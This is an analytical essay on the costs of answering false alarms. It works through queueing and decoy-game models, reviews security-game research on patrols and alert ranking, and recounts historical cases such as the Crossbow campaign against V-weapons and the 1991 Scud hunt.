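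If precision stays the same, alarms beyond the team's capacity don't change how many real threats it finds. That number falls only if precision drops as alarms increase, as it usually does when someone loosens a detector. A team that can investigate 40 alarms a day will find 4 real threats at 10 percent precision. If a looser setting sends 80 alarms at 7 percent precision, they include 5.6 real threats on average, but a team that picks 40 at random will find only 2.8 of them. If the detector ranks its alarms by strength, the team could still pick the original 40 and find 4, so loosening the detector does much less harm.

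### Why a little extra work causes long delays

The opportunity cost described so far is work that never gets done because someone answered an alarm instead. Often the work gets done later, and the opportunity cost is the delay.

The standard way to estimate this is a queueing model called M/M/c, where c is the number of units that can respond. With ten officers, it is M/M/10. The average wait before an officer is free is:

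chance that all officers are busy × length of a job / (number of officers × share of time they are free)

The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the chance that everyone is busy. If ten officers are each busy 80 percent of the time, there is a 41 percent chance that all of them are busy at once, and the average wait is 0.205 of a job's length. If the workload then rises by 5 percent, each officer is busy 84 percent of the time and the average wait rises to 0.315 of a job's length, an increase of about 54 percent. For jobs that take an hour, callers wait 19 minutes on average instead of 12.

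The wait grows so quickly because the extra work affects both parts of the formula. It raises the chance that everyone is busy from 41 to 50 percent, and it reduces the spare capacity that clears the queue from the equivalent of 2 officers to 1.6. The same 5 percent increase adds very little to the wait on a quiet shift and far more on a very busy one.

| Share of time officers are busy | Average wait (in job lengths) | Average wait after 5% more work | Waiting imposed on other callers by each added job |
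|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.06 |
| 80% | 0.205 | 0.315 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.669 | 1.471 | 16 |

The last column gives the opportunity cost of answering an extra alarm when all other work eventually gets done. When responders are busy 50 percent of the time, spending an hour on one more alarm adds about three and a half minutes to other callers' total waiting time. It adds 2.2 hours at 80 percent and 16 hours at 90 percent. If an hour's delay does 1 unit of harm on average, an alarm that yields 5 units of benefit is worth answering at 50 or 80 percent but not at 90 percent.

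The model assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that job lengths vary widely around an average, and that any officer can do any job alone. It also assumes that callers wait as long as necessary, that officers answer calls in order of arrival, and that no extra officers come on duty. Real waits will be longer than the model's estimates if storms set off many alarms at once or if calls need two officers. They will be roughly half as long as the estimates if every job takes the same time. At very high workloads, an eight-hour shift may end before the queue reaches its long-run average.

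Assuming a steady arrival rate can greatly affect how many alerts expire. In the Pix simulation, 52 percent of the fixed rule's alerts expired when analysts were spread evenly over the day. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match the arrival of payments cut this to 2 percent.

Dispatchers often send alarms to the front of the queue, which moves the delay onto other callers. Kella and Yechiali (1985), in *Waiting Times in the Non-Preemptive Priority M/M/C Queue*, analysed this arrangement for officers who always finish the job they are on. According to teaching notes from the Technion, an Israeli university, their result amounts to taking the ordinary formula for the average wait and changing the divisor. For two groups of jobs, with C as the chance that all officers are busy:

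wait for priority jobs = C × job length / (officers × (1 − share of capacity used by priority jobs))

wait for other jobs = wait for priority jobs / (share of time officers are free)

The next table applies these formulas to the officers who were busy 80 percent of the time before alarms added another 5 percent to their work. Each job takes an hour.

| How dispatchers treat the added alarms | Average wait for alarms | Average wait for other jobs |
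|---|---|---|
| No added alarms | n/a | 12 minutes |
| In order of arrival | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Ahead of other jobs | 3 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Behind other jobs | 95 minutes | 15 minutes |

Giving alarms top priority delays other callers only a little here because the added alarms take up only 4 percent of the officers' capacity. If alarms took up 50 percent and other jobs 34 percent, the officers would be exactly as busy, but other callers would wait 38 minutes while alarms waited 6. A rule that sends every alarm to the front of the queue may therefore work well for a new sensor but badly after the city buys more of them.

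Even when alarms get the lowest priority, other callers wait 15 minutes instead of 12, because an officer who has started on an alarm stays until the job is finished. Avoiding that delay would mean leaving some alarms unanswered or letting officers interrupt an alarm response to take another call.

### When sensor information is worth most

Information about a threat is useful only if it could change the response. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, a paper on diagnostic tests, describes a probability of disease above which a doctor should treat the patient without testing. A disease can also be so unlikely that even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment.

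Answering the alarm costs 3 units and prevents a loss of 50 if the threat is real, so the response threshold is 6 percent. Suppose a perfect check could first reveal whether the threat is real. If the chance of a real threat is 1 percent, the defender would normally ignore the alarm, and the check is worth 0.47 units because it occasionally reveals a threat worth answering. If the chance is 50 percent, the defender would normally respond, and the check is worth 1.5 units because it avoids a wasted response half the time. The check's value peaks at 2.8 units when the chance is 6 percent. A perfect check is always worth most at the response threshold, where responding and ignoring the alarm have the same expected value.

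*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) studies a harder version of the problem, in which a defender must divide one budget between preventing attacks on computers and cleaning up afterwards. The defender spends on prevention first. If the attacker puts effort Y into a computer and the defender spends P on protecting it, the chance that the attack succeeds is Y/(Y + P). Imperfect sensors then indicate which computers the attacker may have compromised. The defender uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each computer is compromised, then divides the rest of the budget among the computers for clean-up. Spending more on clean-up restores a compromised computer sooner, but with diminishing returns. The defender aims to minimise the total harm done while computers are compromised.

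According to the paper's first theorem, a defender with better sensors should spend more on prevention and less on clean-up. The proof is loose, but the numerical results show the same pattern. Good sensors let the defender send clean-up money where it's needed, so a smaller reserve is enough.

Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues conclude from another theorem that sensors are most useful against threats that are unlikely but plausible, where perfect sensors reduce expected harm by the largest percentage compared with useless ones. In their plotted example with two computers, this reduction peaks when the chance that the attacker has compromised the first computer is about 10 percent.

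The square-root rule for dividing the clean-up budget helps explain the peak. When the computers are otherwise alike and have no existing defences, the best division without sensors gives each computer money in proportion to the square root of its chance of being compromised. If the chances are 10 and 50 percent, the safer computer gets 31 percent of the money, although nine times in ten it doesn't need any. A perfect sensor frees that money for the other computer whenever the safer one is clean. If the safer computer were certain to be clean, it would get no money even without a sensor, so the sensor would save nothing.

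Two of the theorem's statements conflict. In one, the saving rises steeply as the chance of compromise increases from zero, while in the other it falls as that chance increases from zero to one. With two computers, the saving is zero when the first is certain to be clean, so it must rise before it falls, as it does in the plotted example.

The 10 percent figure also depends on the example. If the clean-up budget equals the constant that sets how quickly extra money loses its effect, the same formulas give a peak of about 15 percent when the second computer has a 50 percent chance of being compromised, and 7 or 8 percent when it has a 10 percent chance. The calculation covers only perfect sensors and holds the attacker's effort fixed, whereas a real attacker might respond to the defences.

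The percentage reduction in harm can also be a poor guide to where sensors would do the most good. With the same clean-up budget and a 50 percent chance for the second computer, perfect sensors reduce expected harm by 21 percent when the first computer's chance is 10 percent, and by 17 percent when it is 50 percent. But the second case has much more harm to reduce, so expected harm falls by 0.50 units there, compared with 0.35 in the first. A defender with only one set of sensors would do better to install them on the pair at greater risk.

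## Opponents who raise false alarms on purpose

An opponent who profits from false alarms can cause more of them, and so can choose how often the alarm is right. Accidental false alarms, such as slammed doors or fireworks mistaken for gunshots, don't become more common because police respond to them. A **decoy** is a cheap false threat made to draw a defender's resources.

### The decoy game

Suppose every alarm comes from an attacker who has sent either a real attack or a decoy. The defender can't tell which, and must either answer the alarm or ignore it. The defender loses 10 by answering, which stops any real attack, and loses 100 by ignoring a real attack. The attacker gains 100 if the defender ignores a real attack, loses 40 if the defender answers one, and gains 10 if the defender answers a decoy. The attacker also loses 2 for each decoy, whether or not the defender answers it.

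| | Defender answers | Defender ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Defender −10, attacker −40 | Defender −100, attacker +100 |
| Decoy | Defender −10, attacker +8 | Defender 0, attacker −2 |

Neither side can settle on a single choice. If the defender always answers alarms, the attacker does best by sending only decoys, which leaves the defender no reason to answer. If the defender always ignores alarms, the attacker sends real attacks, and the defender has to start answering again. The only stable outcome is what game theorists call a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which each side mixes its choices unpredictably, in proportions that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing.

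Let p be the share of alarms that are real. Answering an alarm costs the defender 10, and ignoring it costs 100p on average. The two are equal when:

100p = 10, so p = 10%

If more than 10 percent of alarms were real, the defender would answer all of them and the attacker would switch to decoys. If fewer than 10 percent were real, the defender would answer none and the attacker would switch to real attacks.

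Now let r be the share of alarms that the defender answers. A real attack earns the attacker 100(1 − r) − 40r on average, or 100 − 140r. A decoy earns 10r − 2. The two are equal when:

100 − 140r = 10r − 2, so r = 102/150 = 68%

Out of 1,000 alarms, 100 are then real and the defender answers 680. On average, 32 attacks get through. The defender loses 10 per alarm, the same as if it had answered every one, and the attacker gains 4.8.

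The 10 percent figure is the defender's response threshold (10/100), the precision at which responding breaks even. Decoys push precision down to this threshold, however good the sensor is. An auditor who found that only one alarm in ten was real might blame the sensor for a low figure that the opponent caused.

| Change to the game | Alarms that are real | Alarms answered | Defender's loss per alarm |
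|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 68% | 10 |
| Answering costs the defender 5 instead of 10 | 5% | 68% | 5 |
| An ignored attack costs the defender 200 instead of 100 | 5% | 68% | 10 |
| A decoy costs the attacker 5 instead of 2 | 10% | 70% | 10 |
| Harmless noises cause half of all alarms | 10% | 68% | 10 |

Precision depends only on the defender's costs, and the share of alarms answered depends only on the attacker's. If the defender finds a way to respond with fewer resources, precision will fall, even though each alarm does less damage. In the last row, 20 percent of the attacker's own alarms are real, but harmless noises lower the overall share to 10 percent. Filtering out those noises would not change precision, because the attacker would replace them with decoys. A filter that could tell decoys from attacks would be much more useful.

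Raising the cost of a decoy hardly changes the figures in the table, but it can lead an attacker who is free to do nothing to give up both real attacks and decoys. If a decoy cost 8 and the defender answered 75 percent of alarms, the attacker would lose an average of 5 on a real attack and 0.5 on a decoy.

### Flooding the defender

The defender in this game can ignore an alarm, but some defenders can't, and an attacker may then do better by overwhelming them. *The Effect of Decoys in IED Warfare* (Lin and Washburn, 2010) models insurgents who plant real and fake bombs along a road. Army patrols search the road and have to stop and clear any bomb they find, real or fake, which leaves less time to look for others. Supply convoys also use the road and set off some of the real bombs.

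Fake bombs pile up if insurgents plant them faster than patrols can clear them. Suppose patrols spend 20 hours a day on the road and take half an hour to clear each fake. Forty fakes a day would use up all of that time, leaving none for the real bombs, which would stay in place until a convoy hit them.

In Lin and Washburn's example, if a fake costs a quarter as much as a real bomb, the insurgents do the most damage by spending half their budget on fakes, which is just enough to keep the patrols fully occupied. They plant half as many real bombs as they could have, yet do about a quarter more damage than they would with no fakes. If a fake costs a third as much, they do best with none. A moderate number is never the best choice in the example, because fakes have their full effect only when the patrols are fully occupied. A defender who has seen few fakes so far shouldn't assume that an attacker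 would introduce them gradually.

The model does not let patrols choose to drive past a suspicious object, and it assumes that convoys keep running however much damage they suffer. As of 2010, Lin and Washburn knew of no systematic use of fake bombs to delay patrols in Iraq or Afghanistan, although insurgents had occasionally used a fake to hold a patrol in place for a second attack. Armies in the Second World War did use fakes to cause delay, including a large fraction of the antitank "mines" they laid.

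*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) models an attacker who divides a fixed force between a real target and a diversion. The defender gets an imperfect signal of where the larger part is going, then divides its own force. If the signal is poor, the attacker always feints, but puts less than half of the force into the diversion. If the signal is good, small feints don't work, so the attacker feints only some of the time and puts more than half of the force into the diversion when it does. Improving an already good signal helps the attacker, because the defender is more likely to notice a large feint and act on it.

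The main military example is Operation Fortitude, the Allied plan to convince Germany that the 1944 invasion of France would come at Calais instead of Normandy. The Allies invented an army group, with inflatable tanks and plywood aircraft near Dover and coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept. Nineteen German divisions were still at Calais after the Normandy landings began. The deception had an opportunity cost for the Allies too, since they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy.

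### Patrols that an attacker can watch

A defender can sometimes do better by committing to a plan in advance. In the decoy game, suppose the defender announces that it will answer a random 70 percent of alarms, and keeps to this. A real attack then earns the attacker 2 on average and a decoy earns 5, so the attacker sends only decoys. The defender loses 7 per alarm instead of 10. Every alarm is false, so precision is zero, but no real attacks get through. If a manager saw that every alarm was false and stopped answering, the real attacks would resume.

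Researchers call such models security games. The defender commits to a plan, usually a partly random one, and the attacker studies it before deciding where to strike. Police have used security games to place checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, and the U.S. government has used them to assign air marshals to flights.

*Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti, 2015) adds an alarm to a game in which one guard patrols a map of connected places, some of which are targets. Each target has a value and a number of turns that an attack on it takes. The attacker watches the guard and chooses which target to attack and when. The alarm signals that an attack has begun but gives only a rough location, as when a drone spots a truck in a closed part of a wildlife reserve but can't show where the poachers are heading.

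If the alarm detects every attack and never sounds falsely, the guard's best plan is to wait in a well-chosen spot and respond to signals. *Multi-resource defensive strategies for patrolling games with alarm systems* (2016), by the same researchers, extends this to several guards. In a test case based on Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, waiting was still best with an error rate of up to 30 percent. The 2015 paper calls these errors false positives, but its alarm model has no false positives, so they are probably missed attacks.

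When an alarm misses some attacks, waiting for it to sound can be a bad plan. Suppose a guard stands beside one of two buildings, and the alarm stays silent during half of all attacks. An attacker who chooses the other building will succeed at least half the time. If the guard can walk between the buildings fast enough to visit each one before anyone could finish an attack, patrolling stops every attack. In *A Security Game Combining Patrolling and Alarm–Triggered Responses* (2016), Basilico and colleagues proved that the best waiting plan can be arbitrarily worse than the best patrol. In their simulations with 20 targets, the best patrol-planning method beat waiting by up to about 10 percent on maps with few connections and 35 percent on maps with many. The advantage disappeared as the miss rate approached zero. A simpler method, which gave priority to the most valuable targets, rarely beat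 waiting.

None of these alarm models includes false alarms. According to the 2015 paper, an earlier model became too hard to solve once it allowed them, and the researchers left them for future work. This is a serious gap because a decoy can exploit a guard who waits in one place and rushes to every signal.

*Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (De Nittis and Gatti, 2018) came closer to the problem by giving the attacker several attacks to use in any order. The attacker can use one to draw the guard away and then strike the place the guard has left. Both attacks are real, so the guard can't save time by ignoring the first. A guard who plans for one attacker too many or too few may achieve only a tiny fraction of what a correct guess would have allowed.

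### Drones that miss poachers

*To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) describes a game based on drones that search for poachers at night in South Africa. The defender assigns rangers and drones to sites in a park. A drone can't stop a poacher, but it can call a nearby ranger or switch on its lights as a warning that a ranger is close. The poacher knows the defender's overall plan but not where the rangers and drones are that night. The poacher chooses a site, sees whether a drone is there with its lights on, and then either goes ahead or runs away.

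The drones' software sometimes misses a poacher. In simulations with ten sites, one ranger and three drones, Bondi and colleagues raised the miss rate from 0 to 90 percent. The defender's average payoff fell by 12 percent if the plan allowed for misses and by 210 percent if it didn't, turning a gain into a loss. In a separate simulation of a real park with a 30 percent miss rate, a defender who ignored the misses did worse than one with no drones. Poachers could exploit a plan that ignored misses by going to sites that had a drone but no ranger to back it up.

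The better plan often sends rangers to check sites where a drone has seen nothing. It also switches on the lights without a detection, so here the defender raises false alarms on purpose. The bluff works because the poacher doesn't know whether the drone has seen anything. But even a good plan can't fully make up for a poor sensor. Extra drones were more useful than an extra ranger when the miss rate was 30 percent, but less useful when it was 80 percent.

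The game excludes false detections on the grounds that rangers can often check the video themselves. It also lets a ranger move to a neighbouring site without penalty. Under these two assumptions, responding has no opportunity cost, so the results can't show how many doubtful detections a real team of rangers should answer.

### Ranking security alerts

Computer security teams usually receive more alerts than they can investigate, so they rank them. If the ranking is fixed, an attacker can work out which alerts the team will never reach. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019), a survey, gives the example of a team that spends all its time on high-value systems, so an attacker can break into moderately valuable ones without trying to hide.

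Suppose a team receives ten alerts a day about its main servers and ten about its office computers, and can investigate ten in total. An undetected attack causes a loss of 100 on a server and 50 on an office computer. If the team always checks the server alerts, the attacker targets the office computers and the team loses 50. If it instead checks a random two-thirds of the server alerts and one-third of the others, an attack on either causes an average loss of about 33, which is a third lower and requires no extra staff.

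*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) works out random rankings for a much larger version of this problem. In each period, ordinary users set off false alerts, attacks set off more alerts, and the team investigates as many as its budget allows. An attack succeeds if the team checks none of the alerts it caused. The researchers trained one program to attack and another to defend, with each learning the best reply to the other's strategies. In tests on network intrusions and fraud, the trained defender did better than the alternatives, and it still did in nearly all cases when the researchers broke some of the model's assumptions.

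Those assumptions favor the attacker, who can see every outstanding alert and knows the team's strategy, but not which alerts it will pick next. They also favor the defender, who knows the attacker's budget and the cost of each kind of attack. The false alerts come from ordinary users at rates the team can learn from old records, but an attacker who sent decoys could change those rates. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) studies a similar ranking problem, but with several potential attackers who may give up if they are likely enough to be caught.

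Decoys can also make people worse at judging the alerts they do investigate. Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, modelled an operator whose attention shifts whenever a new alert appears. Their remedy is to highlight only some alerts, such as every second or third, and automatically dismiss the rest. Suppose alerts arrive every two minutes, and an operator recognises 20 percent of real attacks in two minutes but 90 percent in six. Looking at every alert would catch 20 percent of real attacks on average, while looking at every third would catch 90 percent of a third of them, or 30 percent. Huang and Zhu found that deliberately ignoring some alerts kept risk lowest.

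In their model, a fixed share of alerts are decoys, and the attacker can't react to the schedule. An attacker who discovered that the operator saw only every third alert could time the real attacks to fall in between. Highlighting alerts at random, with the same average gap, would make that harder, though some alerts would then get less time than others.

### Nuisance raids, decoy drones and hoax calls

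Both sides in the Second World War sent small nuisance raids to divert defenders and to set off air-raid sirens that kept factory workers and resting troops awake. Everyone within earshot of a siren had to respond, so a single aircraft that sent 50,000 workers to shelters for half an hour would have wasted 25,000 hours of work, even if it dropped no bombs.

Russia now uses decoys on a large scale against Ukraine. It launched 53,732 drones in 2025, up from 10,849 in 2024, according to a Ukrainian government count in online.ua's *The CCD revealed Russia's new tactics during airstrikes on Ukraine*. From January to October 2026 it launched at least 57,549 long-range drones, including decoys, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. In autumn 2025 a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said about 40 percent of the drones were decoys, according to Censor.NET's *Enemy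 uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks*. Most of the rest were Shaheds, which are Iranian-designed long-range attack drones.

Many Russian decoys are made of painted foam and plywood, but in flight defenders can't tell them from armed drones, according to bb.lv's *Москва девятикратно увеличила число запущенных по Украине дронов* (2025), a Russian-language summary of New York Times reporting. Ukraine said it shot down or jammed 88 percent of drones and decoys in 2025 up to September, down from 93 percent in the same period of 2024. Decoys may have contributed to the decline, but Russia had also begun sending drones in larger waves and on more complicated routes.

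With 60 percent of drones armed, precision is probably well above the break-even point for any cheap way of shooting them down. The attacker in the decoy game would respond by sending more decoys. But that attacker loses 40 when the defender stops an attack, whereas Russia expects to lose every drone it launches, including those that get through. Its decoys probably serve mainly to use up ammunition and attention, like the fake bombs in Lin and Washburn's model.

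Some decoys also carry explosives, which makes them harder to ignore. In the decoy game, if one decoy in ten carried a full-strength warhead, the defender would lose 10 on average by ignoring a decoy, the same as by answering it. The defender would then never gain by ignoring an alarm, even if it could tell decoys from ordinary attack drones. In November 2026, the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* described an enlarged version of the Gerbera, a common Russian decoy, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres.

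Ukraine uses decoys too. Up to 60 percent of the Ukrainian drones that Russia shot down in May 2026 had no warhead, according to Rybar, a Russian war channel quoted in Soha's *Ukraine sử dụng UAV giả để lừa hệ thống phòng không Nga*. The figure is weak evidence, since it comes second-hand from one side in the war.

Unlike militaries that use decoys, people who make hoax emergency calls usually have no real attack to hide. In "swatting", someone reports a fictitious shooting or hostage-taking to send armed police to another person's home. The response can do harm as well as waste time. In December 2017, a hoax call sent police to a man's home in Wichita, Kansas, and an officer shot him dead after he came to the front door.

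A hoaxer with the payoffs from the decoy game gains an average of 10r − 2 per call, where r is the share of such reports that police answer, so the hoaxer benefits from calling whenever police answer more than 20 percent. Police can deter hoaxers by tracing and prosecuting them, since they can't ignore four-fifths of reported shootings. If a conviction reduced the hoaxer's payoff by 100, a chance of conviction above 8 percent would make the hoaxer lose on average, even if police answered every call.

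## Measuring what air forces gave up to hunt V-weapons and Scuds

Military records show where aircraft went, so the gross commitment to a threat is fairly easy to add up. The net diversion is harder to measure because it depends on what the aircraft could have done instead. In 1945, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government inquiry into the results of the air war, estimated the net diversion for Crossbow, the Allied campaign against German V-1 flying bombs and V-2 rockets.

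### The threat and the response

In 1943 the Allies knew that Germany was building something on the French coast but not what it was for. By 24 November, they had found seven enormous concrete installations and 38 smaller ones with buildings shaped like skis. *CROSSBOW*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, recounts that many scientists expected rockets weighing as much as 100 tons and pilotless aircraft of up to 20 tons. The actual rocket, the V-2, weighed about 12 tons, and the pilotless aircraft, the V-1, weighed a little over two. In February 1944 General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, still suspected that the sites were a German feint.

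The V-2, like the V-1, was inaccurate. According to Kloeppel's *The Military Utility of German Rocketry During World War II* (1997), the German army wanted half of its rockets to land within about half a mile of the target at a range of 200 miles. In practice, the V-2 could reliably hit only an area about nine miles across. After the Allies captured the bridge at Remagen in 1945, Germany fired 11 V-2s at it. All missed, most by less than two miles and one by 40.

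Kloeppel quotes Winston Churchill's calculation that 120 V-weapons a day, with none shot down, would have delivered only two or three one-ton bombs per square mile per week. Germany aimed most of its V-weapons at London and the Belgian port of Antwerp.

Kipphut (2003), in *Crossbow and Gulf War Counter-Scud Efforts*, counts a gross commitment of 68,913 Allied sorties (flights by one aircraft) and 136,789 tons of bombs against V-weapon targets between August 1943 and April 1945. At its height, from August 1943 to August 1944, the campaign, called Crossbow, took 13.7 percent of the strategic bombers' sorties and 15.5 percent of their tonnage.

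### The counterfactual count

In a counterfactual count, an analyst checks day by day what else the diverted aircraft could have done, and includes only sorties with a useful alternative in the net diversion. For example, if a commander sends 100 bombers against launch sites in France on each of three days and would otherwise have sent them to Germany, the net diversion includes only the sorties that would have been useful over Germany.

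| Conditions over Germany | Sent to France | Could have bombed Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 100 | 100, aiming by sight |
| Cloud over the targets | 100 | 100, aiming by radar |
| Storms along the route | 100 | 0 |

The gross commitment is 300 sorties, and the net diversion is 200. Half of those 200 would have been "blind" attacks, in which crews bombed through cloud using radar, usually much less accurately.

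The Strategic Bombing Survey estimated how much of the Eighth Air Force's effort in Crossbow, the campaign against V-weapons, could have gone to bombing Germany instead. The Eighth was the main American bomber force in Britain. Taking into account the weather over Germany, the distance to targets there and the hours of daylight, the survey estimated that 11.5 percent of the Eighth's Crossbow effort could have gone to visual attacks and another 26.2 percent to blind ones. Together, these were about 6,100 sorties, or 4.5 percent of the Eighth's total effort.

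These figures imply that the Eighth flew about 16,200 Crossbow sorties, or 12 percent of its total effort. About 10,100 of them, more than 60 percent, could not have been used against Germany. The launch sites were a short flight from England, so bombers could reach them on days too short or too stormy for a raid on Germany.

On 28 June 1944 Spaatz complained that Crossbow was a "diversion" from attacking the German air force and industry, according to *World War II Operation Crossbow*, an encyclopedia article. He proposed making it a secondary priority. He argued that bad weather over Germany would still leave enough days for bombing the launch sites. His plan would have diverted almost no bombing from Germany, but it would have left the sites alone whenever the weather over Germany was good.

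### What the count leaves out

The 4.5 percent figure measures only lost attacks on Germany. Bombers that couldn't reach Germany might have attacked railways in France or supported the armies in Normandy, so some of the 10,100 sorties with no use over Germany also had an opportunity cost. Kipphut argues that Crossbow left needs unmet in northern France as well as in the bombing of Germany. He notes that Spaatz had to keep sending heavy bombers against fixed launch sites after July 1944 because the British government insisted on it, although Allied intelligence had confirmed by then that the sites were out of action. Those raids had almost no benefit, so any useful target would have been better.

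Counting visual and blind attacks equally has the opposite effect and overstates the loss. If a blind attack did a quarter as much damage as a visual one, the 6,100 lost sorties would be worth about 2,900 visual ones, or 2.2 percent of the Eighth's effort. The one-quarter ratio is only an assumption, but some such adjustment is necessary whenever the alternatives differ in quality.

The count also gives every visual attack on Germany the same value, although a raid on an important factory on one of the few clear days there could have mattered far more than an average raid. It also leaves out losses. A crew shot down over a launch site could not fly to Germany the next week, but a crew sent to France may have survived because it was not over Germany.

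The estimate doesn't cover the Royal Air Force's heavy bombers, which flew largely at night and so could have been put to different uses. If their net diversion was the same fraction of their gross commitment as the Eighth's, the 13.7 percent for all strategic bombers would fall to about 5 percent. The estimate also leaves out other kinds of aircraft, and for some of these Crossbow took up a much larger share of the effort.

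| Force and period | Share of its sorties spent on Crossbow |
|---|---|
| Strategic bombers, whole war | 5.6% |
| Strategic bombers, August 1943 to August 1944 | 13.7% |
| Tactical aircraft, August 1943 to August 1944 | 17% |
| Reconnaissance from Britain, May 1943 to March 1944 | Nearly 40% |
| RAF Fighter Command's offensive sorties against V-2 launches | 79% |

These are all gross figures. The first two describe the same force, and the whole-war figure is lower mainly because it includes years with no V-weapon sites to bomb.

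The loss of reconnaissance may have been more serious than the loss of bombing. Aircraft took more than 1.25 million photographs for Crossbow, on flights that could have photographed German factories or the defences in Normandy. The 40 percent figure doesn't show how many of those flights had a better use. But planners used photographs to choose bombing targets, so a shortage of photographs could have made other raids less effective, and a count of bomber sorties would not measure that effect.

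Fighter Command gave up less than its 79 percent suggests. Kipphut notes that it flew these 4,600 sorties against V-2 sites after the threat of German bombers had passed, when it had less other work to do.

Kipphut nevertheless calls Crossbow a major diversion that could have endangered the whole Allied strategy if it had continued. He relies mainly on the gross commitment and on General Eisenhower's order of June 1944, which he says put V-weapon sites ahead of every other air operation, including support for the Normandy landings. Kloeppel says the sites came second to Normandy and that the order moved about 30 percent of the bombers away from German industry. If Kloeppel is right, most of the loss fell on the bombing of Germany, which the survey did try to measure. An average of 4.5 percent could also include a much larger loss during a few weeks of good summer weather.

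The British Air Ministry estimated that the first phase of the V-1 attacks cost Britain 3.8 times what it cost Germany. This suggests that the V-1 was a good bargain for Germany, but it doesn't measure what Britain gave up by fighting it. That loss depends on whether a country has spare aircraft, and a country with none can be badly hurt even if it spends no more than its enemy.

### What the bombing achieved

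Germany originally planned to start firing V-1s at London on 15 January 1944, but the first came on 13 June, five months late. The Strategic Bombing Survey attributed about three months or more of the delay to air attack. German trouble developing the weapon also caused some of the delay.

The Allies achieved this delay largely by bombing the ski-shaped sites. According to *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, an essay on the bombing of mobile missiles by the pseudonymous secretaryrofdefenserock, the Germans worked on 96 of these sites but fired missiles from no more than two. The Germans then switched to simpler sites with prefabricated buildings and better camouflage. The Allies found more than 60 of these before the first launch and bombed them heavily, with no marked effect on the rate of fire.

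Estimating a raid's benefits also requires a counterfactual. In August 1943, 571 British bombers dropped nearly 2,000 tons on the research station at Peenemünde and killed more than 700 people, including a leading rocket expert. In one passage, Kloeppel credits the raid with delaying rocket production by six months, and in another with delaying the V-2's use by at least two months. But according to the official American history, the bombs apparently missed the most critical equipment, and the Germans had probably already planned to move production elsewhere. If they would have moved anyway, any delay caused by the move was not a benefit of the raid.

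Bombing achieved very little after the missile launches began. The Germans launched just over 80 a day on average in the summer of 1944, and according to German sources, air attack never prevented a launch. Kipphut calls the bombing before the launches began a qualified success and the bombing afterward a "dismal failure". The net diversion of 4.5 percent is an average over both phases, but the benefits of the previous winter's raids were irrelevant to a commander deciding in July 1944 whether to continue.

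The delay may have greatly helped the Allies. Their armies eventually overran the launch sites in France, so a later start reduced the total number of missiles launched from there. At 80 a day, three more months of firing would have meant about 7,200 more missiles. If 23 percent had hit London, as in the actual V-1 campaign, there would have been roughly 1,700 more hits. This estimate is rough because the Germans might not have reached that rate so early, and British defences would have been less prepared. Eisenhower thought the invasion of Normandy would have been exceedingly difficult, and perhaps impossible, if Germany had been able to use the weapons six months earlier.

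Once V-1 attacks began, defences did much more than bombing to stop them. In July 1944, the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, where radar aimed them and new fuses set off shells near their targets. Kloeppel reports that the share of incoming V-1s shot down rose from 43 percent in the first week to 83 percent by September. The number shot down each week increased from 50 to 170, while the fighter force needed shrank from 180 aircraft to 120, freeing 60 for other work.

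No gun or fighter could reliably stop a V-2, which fell faster than sound. But the British Chiefs of Staff kept a "virtual ban" on using strategic bombers against rocket targets, according to an official despatch in The Gazette, the government's journal of record. The Germans were firing too few V-2s to need large stores near the launch area, which left little worth bombing. If they had fired many more, they would have needed stockpiles of rockets and fuel. According to the despatch, the Chiefs of Staff would then have considered lifting the ban, because the attacks would have been heavier and the bombers' targets better.

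### What the V-weapons cost Germany

The V-weapons diverted Germany's own resources as well. By 1939, more than a third of its aerodynamic and technological research went to long-range missiles, according to the official American history. Kloeppel puts the cost of the two programmes at about $4 billion, most of it for the V-2. A V-2 cost about 121,000 Reichsmarks to build, as much as 24 V-1s at about 5,000 each, though the two carried warheads of similar weight. Germany also placed as many heavy anti-aircraft guns around the V-1 sites in France as it had around Hamburg.

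Kloeppel equates total V-weapon production with 24,000 fighters. As a measure of opportunity cost, this figure has the same weakness as the gross count of Allied sorties. Germany could have used 24,000 more fighters only if it also had the engines, fuel and trained pilots for them. The V-weapon programmes would have helped Allied bombers only to the extent that they reduced the number of fighters Germany could fly.

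These costs don't reduce what the Allies gave up, but they matter in judging which side came out ahead. Both sides may have lost more useful work to the V-weapons than they gained.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

In January 1991, a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq to force it out of Kuwait. Iraq responded by firing Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. It fired 88 during the war. Iraqi engineers had modified most of them to fly twice as far, about 600 km, by cutting the warhead from 800 kg to less than 180 kg. At least half could be expected to miss by more than 2 km. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, considered them "militarily irrelevant".

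The planners expected to deal with the threat by destroying fixed launch sites in western Iraq, but Iraq never used those sites, which in effect served as decoys. It launched from trucks that hid under bridges or in buildings, came out mostly at night and drove off within minutes of firing. The coalition then began round-the-clock patrols to look for the trucks.

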